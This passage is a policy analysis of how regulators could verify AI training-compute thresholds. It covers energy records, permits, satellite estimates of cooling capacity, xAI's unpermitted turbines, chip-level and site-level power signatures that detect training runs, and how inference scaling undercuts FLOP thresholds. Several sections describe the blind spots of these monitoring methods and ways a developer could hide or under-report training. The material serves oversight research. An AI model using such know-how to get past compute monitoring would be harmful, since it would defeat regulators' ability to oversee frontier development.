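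Electricity use could provide a third estimate. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy use, and Erben and colleagues suggest working back from it to chip hours. In the example above, 1,000 H100s fill 125 servers. One such server averaged 7.8 kW in the measurements described earlier, so all 125 would use about 420 MWh in 18 days. A developer that declared a tenth of the true FLOP would have to explain the other 380 MWh. The check is strongest if the energy figure comes from a meter, because otherwise the developer supplies that too.

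Erben and colleagues' other checks depend on third parties. Cloud companies could confirm what a customer rented, but the study finds no clear legal power to make them do so and estimates that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. This check is also weaker for companies such as Google that train models in their own data centres. Regulators could look for models that perform unusually well for their reported FLOP, but a better training method would produce the same pattern as a false report. The study also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers.

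None of this helps a regulator find a developer who reports nothing. To find such developers, Erben and colleagues suggest identity checks on large cloud customers and a map of large computing clusters, which regulators could build partly from satellite images and energy data. So even a rule written in FLOP would probably rely on power data to find the sites where unreported training might happen.

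### Meters, files and surveys

The utility's meter is the most exact source for a site's power use, because the utility bills from it. *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, from the American advocacy group ARI, explains that utilities and grid operators can track a site's total load but not how it divides between computing, cooling and other equipment. That would matter for a threshold like the EU's 500 kW, which covers only computing equipment, but not for one on whole-site power. The meter also misses any electricity the site generates for itself.

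Permit files contain less information about actual power use but are available much earlier. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute. The permit lists the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough of them to power the whole site at peak, so their combined capacity is a fair first estimate of the site's. But Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that. Applications for gas turbines can include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Many local governments, but not all, put these files online, and practice varies even more between countries.

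Grid-connection records are becoming more systematic. According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal that makes utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads, including in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. According to the same report, the body that writes reliability standards for North American grids has proposed another standard for data centres of at least 50 MW on high-voltage lines. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, a 50 MW site of H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten days and 10²⁶ in a little over three months. The register should therefore include the sites of most interest to an AI regulator, although its purpose is to protect the grid.

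Official surveys reach smaller sites, but the United States has no equivalent of the EU's yearly reporting, so its national figures come from models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates electricity use from equipment shipments, the typical consumption of each device and simulations of cooling. It projects that data centres will use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. Such estimates can guide national planning, but they don't measure any particular site.

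On 27 November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of every data centre with a design capacity of at least 1 MW, starting in 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of respondents at about 1,400 and says that the public can comment until 26 January. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to 商傳媒. On 1 December Congress passed a bill that requires the agency to add computing sites to one of its existing forms.

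A 1 MW site of H100s would take nearly a year and a half to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the survey would cover almost every American site that could matter for frontier training. But a survey designed for statistics may not give an AI safety regulator the names and addresses it would need. ARI, which had called for reporting of this kind, wants a third party to anonymise sensitive data before publication.

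### Estimating power from cooling equipment

A regulator can use satellite images without the site's cooperation. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, and Epoch AI argues that the equipment for removing that heat makes large sites hard to hide. To build its Frontier Data Centers dataset, Epoch AI's analysts start with news reports, permits and other databases, then search satellite images for each site's exact location. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. In Madison County, Mississippi, they identified an Amazon site by its resemblance to the company's buildings in Indiana.

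The next step is to turn the images into megawatts. Analysts identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove from features such as the number of fans and their diameter. Two formulas then give the power:

computing power = heat capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

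site power = computing power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than computers, such as power supplies and lights. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW of cooling by standard industry conversions.

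Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its image-based model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same figures, however, so errors at new sites could be larger. Epoch AI estimates more broadly that 80% of its figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. On that basis, a site with 100 MW of computing equipment would usually appear as 71 to 140 MW. An image-based estimate could place a 300 MW site above a 100 MW threshold with some confidence, but it couldn't show which side of the threshold a site near 100 MW is on.

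Misidentifying the type of cooling causes much bigger errors. Epoch AI's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of its size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, because it shows no obvious fans from above. Combining several sources helps. For each building at OpenAI's Abilene site, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

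Epoch AI's dataset is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that it includes 46% of the world's installed AI computing (plausible range 30% to 79%), and says that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. A government doing the same work would need trained image analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model privately.

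Images of cooling equipment show a site's capacity but not how much power it uses, so a regulator enforcing a rule based on sustained power would still need a meter or years of operating records.

### Memphis

Much of the power at xAI's data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, has come from gas turbines on site and never passed through a utility's meter. ARI reports that the first site, Colossus, draws 150 MW from the grid. Before its grid connection was complete, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made up the difference with on-site gas turbines, 20 of them without permits. The public learned of this from flights that civil society groups had paid for. *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), a blog summary of a CNBC documentary, gives matching numbers. It adds that xAI had planned to do without the grid, but the data centre's load damaged the turbines, and the company went back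 to grid power with turbines and batteries as backup.

During that period the utility's meter would have shown only part of the site's consumption, and the permit file would have listed fewer than half of the turbines. A separate analysis of satellite data, which ARI also cites, found that peak pollution near the site had risen by 79%. That was evidence that something was burning fuel, but no one could work out from it how many megawatts the turbines produced.

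The same thing happened on a larger scale at Colossus 2. In February 2026 the news organisation Floodlight published drone thermal images of xAI's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) used them to show that turbines were running in breach of federal rules. A thermal camera can tell a hot turbine from a cold one, which an ordinary photograph often can't. To convert that into megawatts, a regulator also needs to know the size of each turbine and how hard it is running.

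In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported that xAI had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2 without federal clean-air permits. According to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026), the number came from messages between the company and regulators and was twice what xAI had admitted. At the end of the month the company, by then called SpaceXAI, agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines at Southaven (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The two counts may not cover the same machines.

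Outside observers established that large generators were running, and continued to confirm it as the company's account changed, but the best count of the generators came from official correspondence. If a power threshold covers on-site generation, regulators would need operators to report it and could check the reports with drones and satellites.

### When each figure arrives, and from whom

| Evidence | Who has to cooperate | What it shows | When it is available |
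|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimate | Developer | Planned, then actual, training FLOP | Shortly before training, final afterwards |
| Cloud billing records | Cloud company | Upper limit on a customer's FLOP | During and after training |
| Permits and connection requests | Local offices, utility | Planned capacity | Months or years before opening |
| Satellite images | Nobody at the site | Cooling capacity | From construction onwards |
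| Utility meter | Utility | Power taken from the grid | Once the site is running |
| Official survey | Site operator | Yearly energy use | After each year |

A large site is visible long before anyone can train a model there. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from construction to operation at just over one year to about 3.6 years. A regulator who watches permits and construction sites will therefore usually have a year or more of warning, though plans can change in that time, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

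A developer can estimate its FLOP total confidently only much later. According to Erben and colleagues, it knows the rough size of a model 3 to 12 months before training, settles the design 1 to 3 months before, and refines the estimate with small test runs in the last few weeks. It has a confident figure once it has committed chips to the run, which the study places a few days to two weeks before training in one passage and three to four weeks before in another. The study recommends a first notification at that stage, a fuller one when training ends, and a third when the model is final.

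The European Commission requires a developer to estimate a model's total training FLOP before the main pretraining run starts and, if the estimate is above 10²⁵, to notify the Commission within two weeks. A developer below the threshold must keep counting, because any further training it does adds to the model's total. A model can therefore cross the threshold months after release. The Frontier Model Forum would limit the paperwork by requiring a report only on the best version of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months.

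A regulator can learn a facility's power capacity during construction, but can measure its average power over months of operation only after those months have passed. A regulator whose rule uses sustained power is therefore in much the same position as one waiting for a final FLOP count.

Knowing a site's power early also gives a regulator little information about its future computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW of power for computing at the site in September 2026 and projects 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, an increase of two-thirds. Over the same period, it projects that computing capacity will grow about four and a half times, from 199,000 H100-equivalents to 904,000. Most of that growth would come from more efficient chips, which a regulator could not detect by counting cooling towers.

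### Which sites a power figure sweeps in

A power threshold applies to ordinary computing as well as to AI. Grist's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026) reports a Harvard-led estimate that 403 American data centres use about 82 terawatt-hours a year. That is an average of 23 MW each, and many of these buildings store files, host websites and run company software. A 20 MW threshold would probably cover many of them, while a 100 MW threshold would leave out most but also miss smaller sites that can train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

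Cryptocurrency mines are a harder case because they can draw as much power as a large AI site. Bitcoin mining chips perform one fixed calculation and can't train a model, so a 100 MW mine contributes no training FLOP. A power rule would need a second condition about chip type to exclude it. Satellite images rarely show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI usually infers them from estimates of what each company has bought, assuming that chips go into use about three months after sale. A regulator with legal powers could instead require the operator to declare its chips, or require chip makers to disclose large sales, as Erben and colleagues suggest.

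## What can a power meter reveal about the computing inside a site?

Once a regulator has found a site and knows which chips it holds, a meter on the supply can show how many megawatts the site draws from moment to moment. That reading is a poor substitute for a FLOP count, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies too much. But a meter that takes readings quickly enough may show whether the site is training a large model or answering customers' questions.

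### Why a joule doesn't buy a fixed amount of arithmetic

A chip draws static power whenever it is on, and dynamic power when its circuits switch between 0 and 1. Engineers estimate the dynamic part with a standard formula:

dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Activity is the share of the circuits that switch on each tick of the chip's clock, and capacitance is the charge those circuits take per volt. A chip that completes several operations per tick spreads the energy over all of them:

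energy per operation = activity × capacitance × voltage² ÷ operations per tick

Clock speed cancels out of the second formula, but it still matters because a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found in *Joule is FLOP* that on recent NVIDIA chips the voltage barely changes at low clock speeds and rises steeply near the maximum.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy an NVIDIA A100 used for matrix multiplications, the core calculation in AI models. The tests covered every combination of five number formats, two memory locations and six sets of data values. Energy use ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. At those rates, one megawatt-hour delivered to the chips could power from 1.8 × 10²⁰ to 4.6 × 10²¹ operations.

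| What changes | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit to 8-bit) | 13.5 |
| Data values | 1.9 |
| Where the data sits in memory | 1.04 |
| Voltage and clock speed | about 1.5 (estimated, not measured) |

Number format matters most because arithmetic on longer numbers uses more circuitry and completes fewer operations per clock cycle. Data values matter because multiplying by zero switches very few circuits. The voltage figure is an estimate because the team couldn't set the clock speed on its computing cluster. It assumes voltage can vary by about 10% either way, which gives a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or roughly 1.5.

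Memory location has a small effect in this task, but that won't hold for every task. Fetching data from the chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory beside the arithmetic circuits, but a matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that moving data took 17.9% of the energy of a large matrix multiplication on the newer B200 chip. The share should be larger for text generation, which reads the whole model from memory for each new token.

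Liu and colleagues also show that two jobs can run at different speeds while drawing the same power. A busy B200 usually runs at its 1,000-watt limit and slows its clock to stay within it. When the team rewrote the multiplication to move less data, the new version finished about 5% sooner, but a meter would have shown 1,000 watts for both.

Utilisation adds more uncertainty because a chip draws static power however little work it does, as *Energy Calculus* (2026) explains. Chung and colleagues found that low utilisation can even reverse the energy saving from shorter number formats. With 8 to 16 requests running at once, 8-bit models used 13–56% more energy per token than 16-bit ones, but with 65 or more requests they used a median of 11% less.

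The variation is even greater when the number of simultaneous requests changes. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of individual chips ten times a second through 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. Processing 256 requests at a time instead of one cut the energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72.

Their data also show that power is quite predictable when the job is known. In fine-tuning, the energy per training step closely followed the calculated FLOP, even for model sizes and batch sizes that the team left out when fitting its formula. For inference, a formula based mainly on the chip, the model's size, and the number and length of requests predicted average power with a median error of 2.7%.

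A regulator with only a meter has to do the reverse and infer the job from the power, but many different jobs produce the same reading. From their A100 measurements, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that power readings alone could leave room for undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity in the worst case. With the most extra checks, that fell to 0.059 times. The lower figure depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no outside inspector can yet verify, and neither figure has an equivalent for a whole site.

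Differences in energy use are a serious problem for a FLOP threshold even among 16-bit calculations. The most energy-intensive of these used twice as much energy as the least, a gap far wider than the European Commission's 30% margin for developers' estimates.

### Recognising training on a single chip

Average power is a poor indicator of whether a site is training models or serving customers, since both can push chips to their limits. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that training clusters leave only about 3% of their power capacity unused at peak, compared with about 21% for inference clusters. But a training site still installing chips would also leave power unused.

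Changes in power over time are more informative, especially when measured close to the chip. Each training step ends by updating the model's parameters, which inference never does. The update mostly involves reading and writing memory, so the chip's power dips briefly.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before. An inspector using this method would need physical access to the machines and probably a continuing presence at the site.

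In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by a single H200 GPU during permitted work, fitted software to those recordings alone, and used it to flag anything that looked different. On a separate day, the software wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second samples from ordinary text generation and 0.1% of those from an idle chip.

An alarm from this system means only that the work differs from what the operator declared. It flagged non-AI calculations and a run that discarded every adjustment and so trained no model. The system also needs a complete record of the declared work. When Kimpson left out the stage in which a model reads a customer's prompt, the software flagged every sample from that stage. A company serving many models to many customers would have far more permitted work to record than Kimpson did with his single small model.

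Most of this detail is lost before it reaches a meter for the whole site. The chip's signal contains patterns that repeat up to 20,000 times a second, but power supplies smooth out changes shorter than about 50 milliseconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). The site's meter also measures the combined power of thousands of chips. A pattern can still show up at the site's meter if it is slow and most of the chips follow it at the same time.

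### The rhythm of a large training run

Large training runs make power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, because thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and calculate again about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to protect the grid from these swings, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% when the exchange begins. Inference servers usually handle requests that start and finish at different times, so their swings have no single rhythm.

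Grid instruments have already recorded a regular swing from data centres. A year of measurements by the American utility Dominion contained one that repeated about every 2.5 seconds, which at first looked like a stability problem, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a regulator could detect training from the rhythm of a site's power draw. Operators rarely release detailed power data, so the team simulated it.

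1. They simulated a site where one training run dominates, alongside four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning runs. The training pattern came from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), a study of grid stability, and assumes that power drops by about 30% during each exchange.
2. For comparison, they simulated the same site with inference in place of the dominant run. The small training jobs stayed, so the detector had to find the large run and not just any training.
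3. They let the rhythm of the dominant run drift. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating chip or a congested network can lengthen the cycle for anything from seconds to hours.
4. They divided each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measured how strongly the power was swinging at each of 23 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second.
5. Their detector then searched for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A path gains points when its frequency is stronger than is typical for that frame and loses points when it jumps to a different frequency:

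score = average over frames of [ln(strength at the chosen frequency ÷ typical strength) − steps moved since the last frame]

The method, called Viterbi tracking, is also used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. A training rhythm scores well even if it drifts, because the path can follow it. Inference leaves only random peaks, and jumping between them lowers the path's score. The team set the alarm level at about 0.91, a score that 1% of the inference recordings exceeded. A perfectly steady rhythm reaches that level if it is about two and a half times as strong as the typical frequency.

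The detector caught all undisguised training runs when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% of them at the most extreme drift the team tried. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

These results assumed a meter that takes 20 readings a second, but detection stayed close to 100% with only two. With one reading a second, it fell to 33%. Detection also fell, to 32%, when each reading was an average over a full second. An electricity bill or a yearly survey would not show the rhythm. Dominion's instruments are fast enough in principle, because they also recorded an oscillation of nearly 15 cycles a second.

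At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording, a site that only serves customers would set off about three false alarms a day. By combining the evidence from a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues got only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

Those false-alarm rates are the weakest part of the evidence because they depend on an inference simulation that Kimpson and colleagues wrote themselves and have not compared with measurements from real servers. The simulated inference has no regular rhythm, but Wang and colleagues measured one on real chips. When a server handled a fixed number of requests, the requests tended to start and finish together, so power rose and fell in a cycle about as long as the average request. With short replies, that cycle could fall within the range the detector searches.

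Other loads can look like training. Kimpson and colleagues list large batches of automated requests, non-AI programs that repeat a regular calculation, and the chips' own power controls. On an A100, they measured a swing from those controls at 0.31–0.45 cycles a second. Dominion's 2.5-second cycle falls in that range, at 0.40 cycles a second, so its frequency alone doesn't prove that training caused it. Kimpson and colleagues expect the swings from separate chips to be out of step and largely cancel out across a big site, but nobody has yet tested the detector on one.

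The rhythm may also be weaker at a real meter than in the simulation, because operators sometimes smooth out power swings to protect the grid, as *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes. Kimpson and colleagues also found that hiding training generally makes it more expensive.

### Using a meter alongside a FLOP rule

A fast meter controlled by the regulator could best support a FLOP rule by showing independently when a large run started and stopped. The hardware method of calculating training FLOP depends on the running time, which normally comes from the developer's own logs.

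Suppose a developer declares 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model trained at the 100 MW site of H100s in the earlier worked example. At 35% utilisation, the run should have taken about 20 days. If the training rhythm in the power data lasted 51 days, the declared total would imply a utilisation of only 14%, below the usual range of 20–60%. The developer might have a good explanation, such as an abandoned first attempt or a second model trained afterwards, but the regulator would know which weeks to ask about.

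A meter could also check an owner's claim that a site runs only inference, which is the situation Kimpson and colleagues simulated. This check would matter most under an agreement that prohibits large training runs. The EU and American laws allow training, so a regulator would learn very little from detecting a run at a site that openly trains models.

A power meter also can't divide a site's computing among the models trained there, or add up the computing done on one model at several sites. A rhythm in the power draw doesn't identify the model, and a permitted fine-tuning job can also produce such a rhythm. The FLOP total that decides whether a law applies would still have to come from the developer's records.

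## What happens to each unit when capability is bought at run time?

A developer's FLOP records cover only the making of a model. But a finished model can do much more if it computes for longer on each task, which researchers call inference scaling. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and corrects itself along the way. A user can also run one model on the same problem many times and keep the best attempt. An agent, a model that uses tools such as a command line and works through a job step by step, can run for days and hand parts of the job to copies of itself. All of these methods use more computation, since a model computes for every token it reads or writes.

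### What extra tokens buy

The most useful measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. For AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), its researchers took 78 of their own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software-engineering tasks from METR, a research group that measures how long a job AI can complete. They had an estimate of how long each task would take a skilled person, and they looked up the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. The two rise together, roughly as a power law:

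tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

As a rough guide, AISI says that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Those round figures fit only the upper part of the range for k. A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so with k = 1 a week's work takes 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute's, for instance 1.2 billion instead of 500,000. With k = 0.7 it takes only about 230 times as many, which is too few to get from thousands to billions.

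A cap on tokens therefore makes a model look weaker than it is, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, with no change to the models themselves, increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. In one simulated network attack, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with a cap below 30 million tokens.

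Extra tokens help far more on some kinds of work than on others, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, one of the technical papers behind AISI's analysis. They gave six models much larger budgets than published tests normally allow:

| Test | Usual budget → new budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points |
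| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is the real exception, because every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. Cyberattacks provide that kind of feedback more readily than the other dangers that safety laws address.

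The gains also slow down. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, and compared them with starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. They scored both with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. They proved that fresh starts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Agents improved faster than that at first and more slowly later, but were still improving at 100 million tokens. On one puzzle, three parallel sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355.

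Parallel attempts are also limited, because someone has to recognise the right answer among them. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ten leading models often failed to recognise it, and that their performance plateaued in long single runs.

### Why the training total stays the same

The trillion-parameter model from the first section took just over 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Running it takes about two FLOP per parameter, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP, for each token. In the next table, the model gets a hundred times more tokens for the same task.

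| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 500,000 | 50 million |
| FLOP at run time | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ |
| Training FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

The long run might finish a task that the short one couldn't, but both use the same parameters, and no rule described so far adds the FLOP of ordinary use to a model's total. Even if a rule did, the long run would add only a millionth of the training FLOP, so the company would have to do a million such runs to match the FLOP used in training.

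*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary code for frontier AI. None of the three attaches a duty to inference.

### Ord's analysis

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord's technical report for the research centre GovAI, gives the fullest account of how this affects thresholds. His main example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Ord argues that with 10,000 times more inference than usual, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

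The arithmetic comes from a rule of thumb in his earlier essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pretraining + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference

Ten thousand is four powers of ten, and 0.7 × 4 is 2.8. The model therefore performs as if its training had taken 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, or about 6 × 10²⁶, six times California's threshold. Ord warns that the rule doesn't show how much the benefit depends on the task, and that existing techniques often plateau well before a 10,000-fold increase in run-time compute.

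Ord then separates inference sold to customers from inference that a company uses in its own work. If each customer's task takes a hundred times more computation, the company can serve only a hundredth as many tasks with the same chips, so a powerful new model spreads more slowly. Customers and outside researchers can also test what the model does when it uses a lot of computation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to consider inference when they assess risk, but only for models the law already covers. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP because of its capabilities, which he notes California's law does not allow.

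A company can run heavy inference internally without outsiders knowing. Staff might use thousands of agents for research, or to write training data for the next model, which has its own counting rules, covered in the next section. Ord reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only once a developer puts a model on the EU market, so a company could improve its best systems for some time before outsiders learned of it. Ansari cites a legal analysis in which Matteo Pistillo reads the Act more broadly, as covering systems in internal use with narrow exceptions, but Ansari adds that nobody has worked out what those duties would mean for inference. The Commission's guidelines require notice before a large training run, but that notice gives a training total and doesn't cover how heavily the company later runs the model.

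One fix would be to include inference in the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, much like Ord's own rule of thumb. Ord objects to using such a sum in law. He argues that a training threshold sorts dangerous models from safe ones, while a threshold that includes inference would depend on how someone uses the model. The same model could then be above the threshold for a customer who ran it for a week and below it for one who asked it a question. He also considers a second, lower threshold of about 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to make good use of long inference, but thinks it would make the rule less clear, and clarity is the rule's main merit. He would still keep thresholds, since the most capable systems are likely to combine heavy training with heavy inference.

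### What a site's power includes

Facility power covers everything that runs on a site, so it rises when people use models more heavily. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated the energy needed to answer a billion questions a day with large models on H100 servers. If all the answers were of ordinary length, they would take 0.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day, a steady 29 MW. If a tenth were long reasoning answers, the total would be 1.7 GWh, or 71 MW, and the long answers would use more than 60% of it. That increase would take the load past a 50 MW threshold without changing the models' training FLOP.

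However, the signal weakens as chips, models and software improve. Oviedo and colleagues expect such improvements to cut the daily energy needed for the same answers from 1.7 GWh to 0.8 GWh, an average of 33 MW.

A site's power also doesn't indicate how many people its computing serves. Suppose the 100 MW site from the earlier worked example runs only inference and draws full power all day.

1. In 24 hours it uses 2,400 MWh, which is 8.64 × 10¹² joules.
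2. Oviedo and colleagues put a typical answer of 300 tokens at 0.31 watt-hours including cooling, or 3.7 joules per token. They add 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking, which makes 4.9 joules. Call it 5.
3. Dividing the day's energy by 5 joules gives about 1.7 trillion tokens written per day.

At 500 tokens per answer, the site could give ordinary users 3.5 billion answers from those tokens, or ten each for 350 million people. For comparison, ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion queries a day by July 2025, according to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026).

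The same tokens could instead run agents. Chung and colleagues compared chips at response speeds of up to one token every 50 milliseconds, or 20 a second. An agent writing nonstop at that speed produces about 1.7 million tokens a day, so the site could run a million agents continuously, or 100,000 for each of ten teams.

| | Chat service | Agent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 100 MW | 100 MW |
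| Tokens written per day | 1.7 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| Who uses them | 350 million people | 10 teams |
| Tokens per user or team | 5,000 | 170 billion |

If a week-long task takes 2 billion tokens, in line with AISI's rough guide, the ten teams could complete about 860 such tasks a day. The true number could be higher, because token budgets for agents normally include the text an agent reads, which takes much less energy than the text it writes. It could also be lower, because AISI's guide is based on the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task, and many runs fail.

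The result also depends heavily on the energy per token. Chung and colleagues measured about 0.4 joules per token for a 235-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. They counted only the chips, which they say account for 50–70% of a data centre's energy, so the whole site would use 0.6–0.8 joules per token. At that rate 100 MW would produce 11 to 15 trillion tokens a day, six to nine times as many as in the example. Part of the gap comes from the model, which uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token. NVIDIA claims a similar improvement from hardware and software, saying its GB200 racks produce ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the H100 generation on one open model.

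The rhythm detector from the previous section wouldn't separate the two uses, because it detects training and both of these are inference. A regulator would need the operator's account of how it divides its computing. Training a large model works best with all the chips in one place, but copies of a finished model can run almost anywhere, so Ord expects inference scaling to make it harder for governments to follow frontier AI by watching the biggest data centres.

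### The defence of training thresholds

Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026) answered Ord's argument. He wrote it on a fellowship at MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on FLOP limits. He grouped models by training compute and compared their published test scores at different token budgets. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every budget, and the gains from extra tokens flattened out in every period he examined. On this view, training compute still identifies the models worth running at scale, because a weak model gains little from most of the extra tokens.

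Ruiloba Portilla's numbers are closer to Ord's than his conclusion suggests. On a test of graduate-level science, models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP did with 111,300. He describes this as 1.4 powers of ten of inference for one of training, which is the same rate as Ord's 0.7 of training for one of inference (1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.71). But 1.6 million is 14 times 111,300, or just under 1.2 powers of ten, so by Ruiloba Portilla's own figures it takes slightly less inference to replace training than Ord assumed. Their disagreement is about how far inference can replace training before a model's performance plateaus.

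AISI's evidence supports the defenders on that point. McFadyen and colleagues gave several models up to 100 million tokens for the 20-hour simulated attack. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving within that budget, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, while newer models got much further. However, developers rarely publish training totals, and the newer models were also trained with better methods, so FLOP may explain only part of the difference. Ruiloba Portilla's own training figures are mostly estimates. He also left out repeated attempts at the same problem, which overtook long single runs in tests by Liu, Mang and colleagues. He found that the number of tokens a model can usefully spend has generally grown over time.

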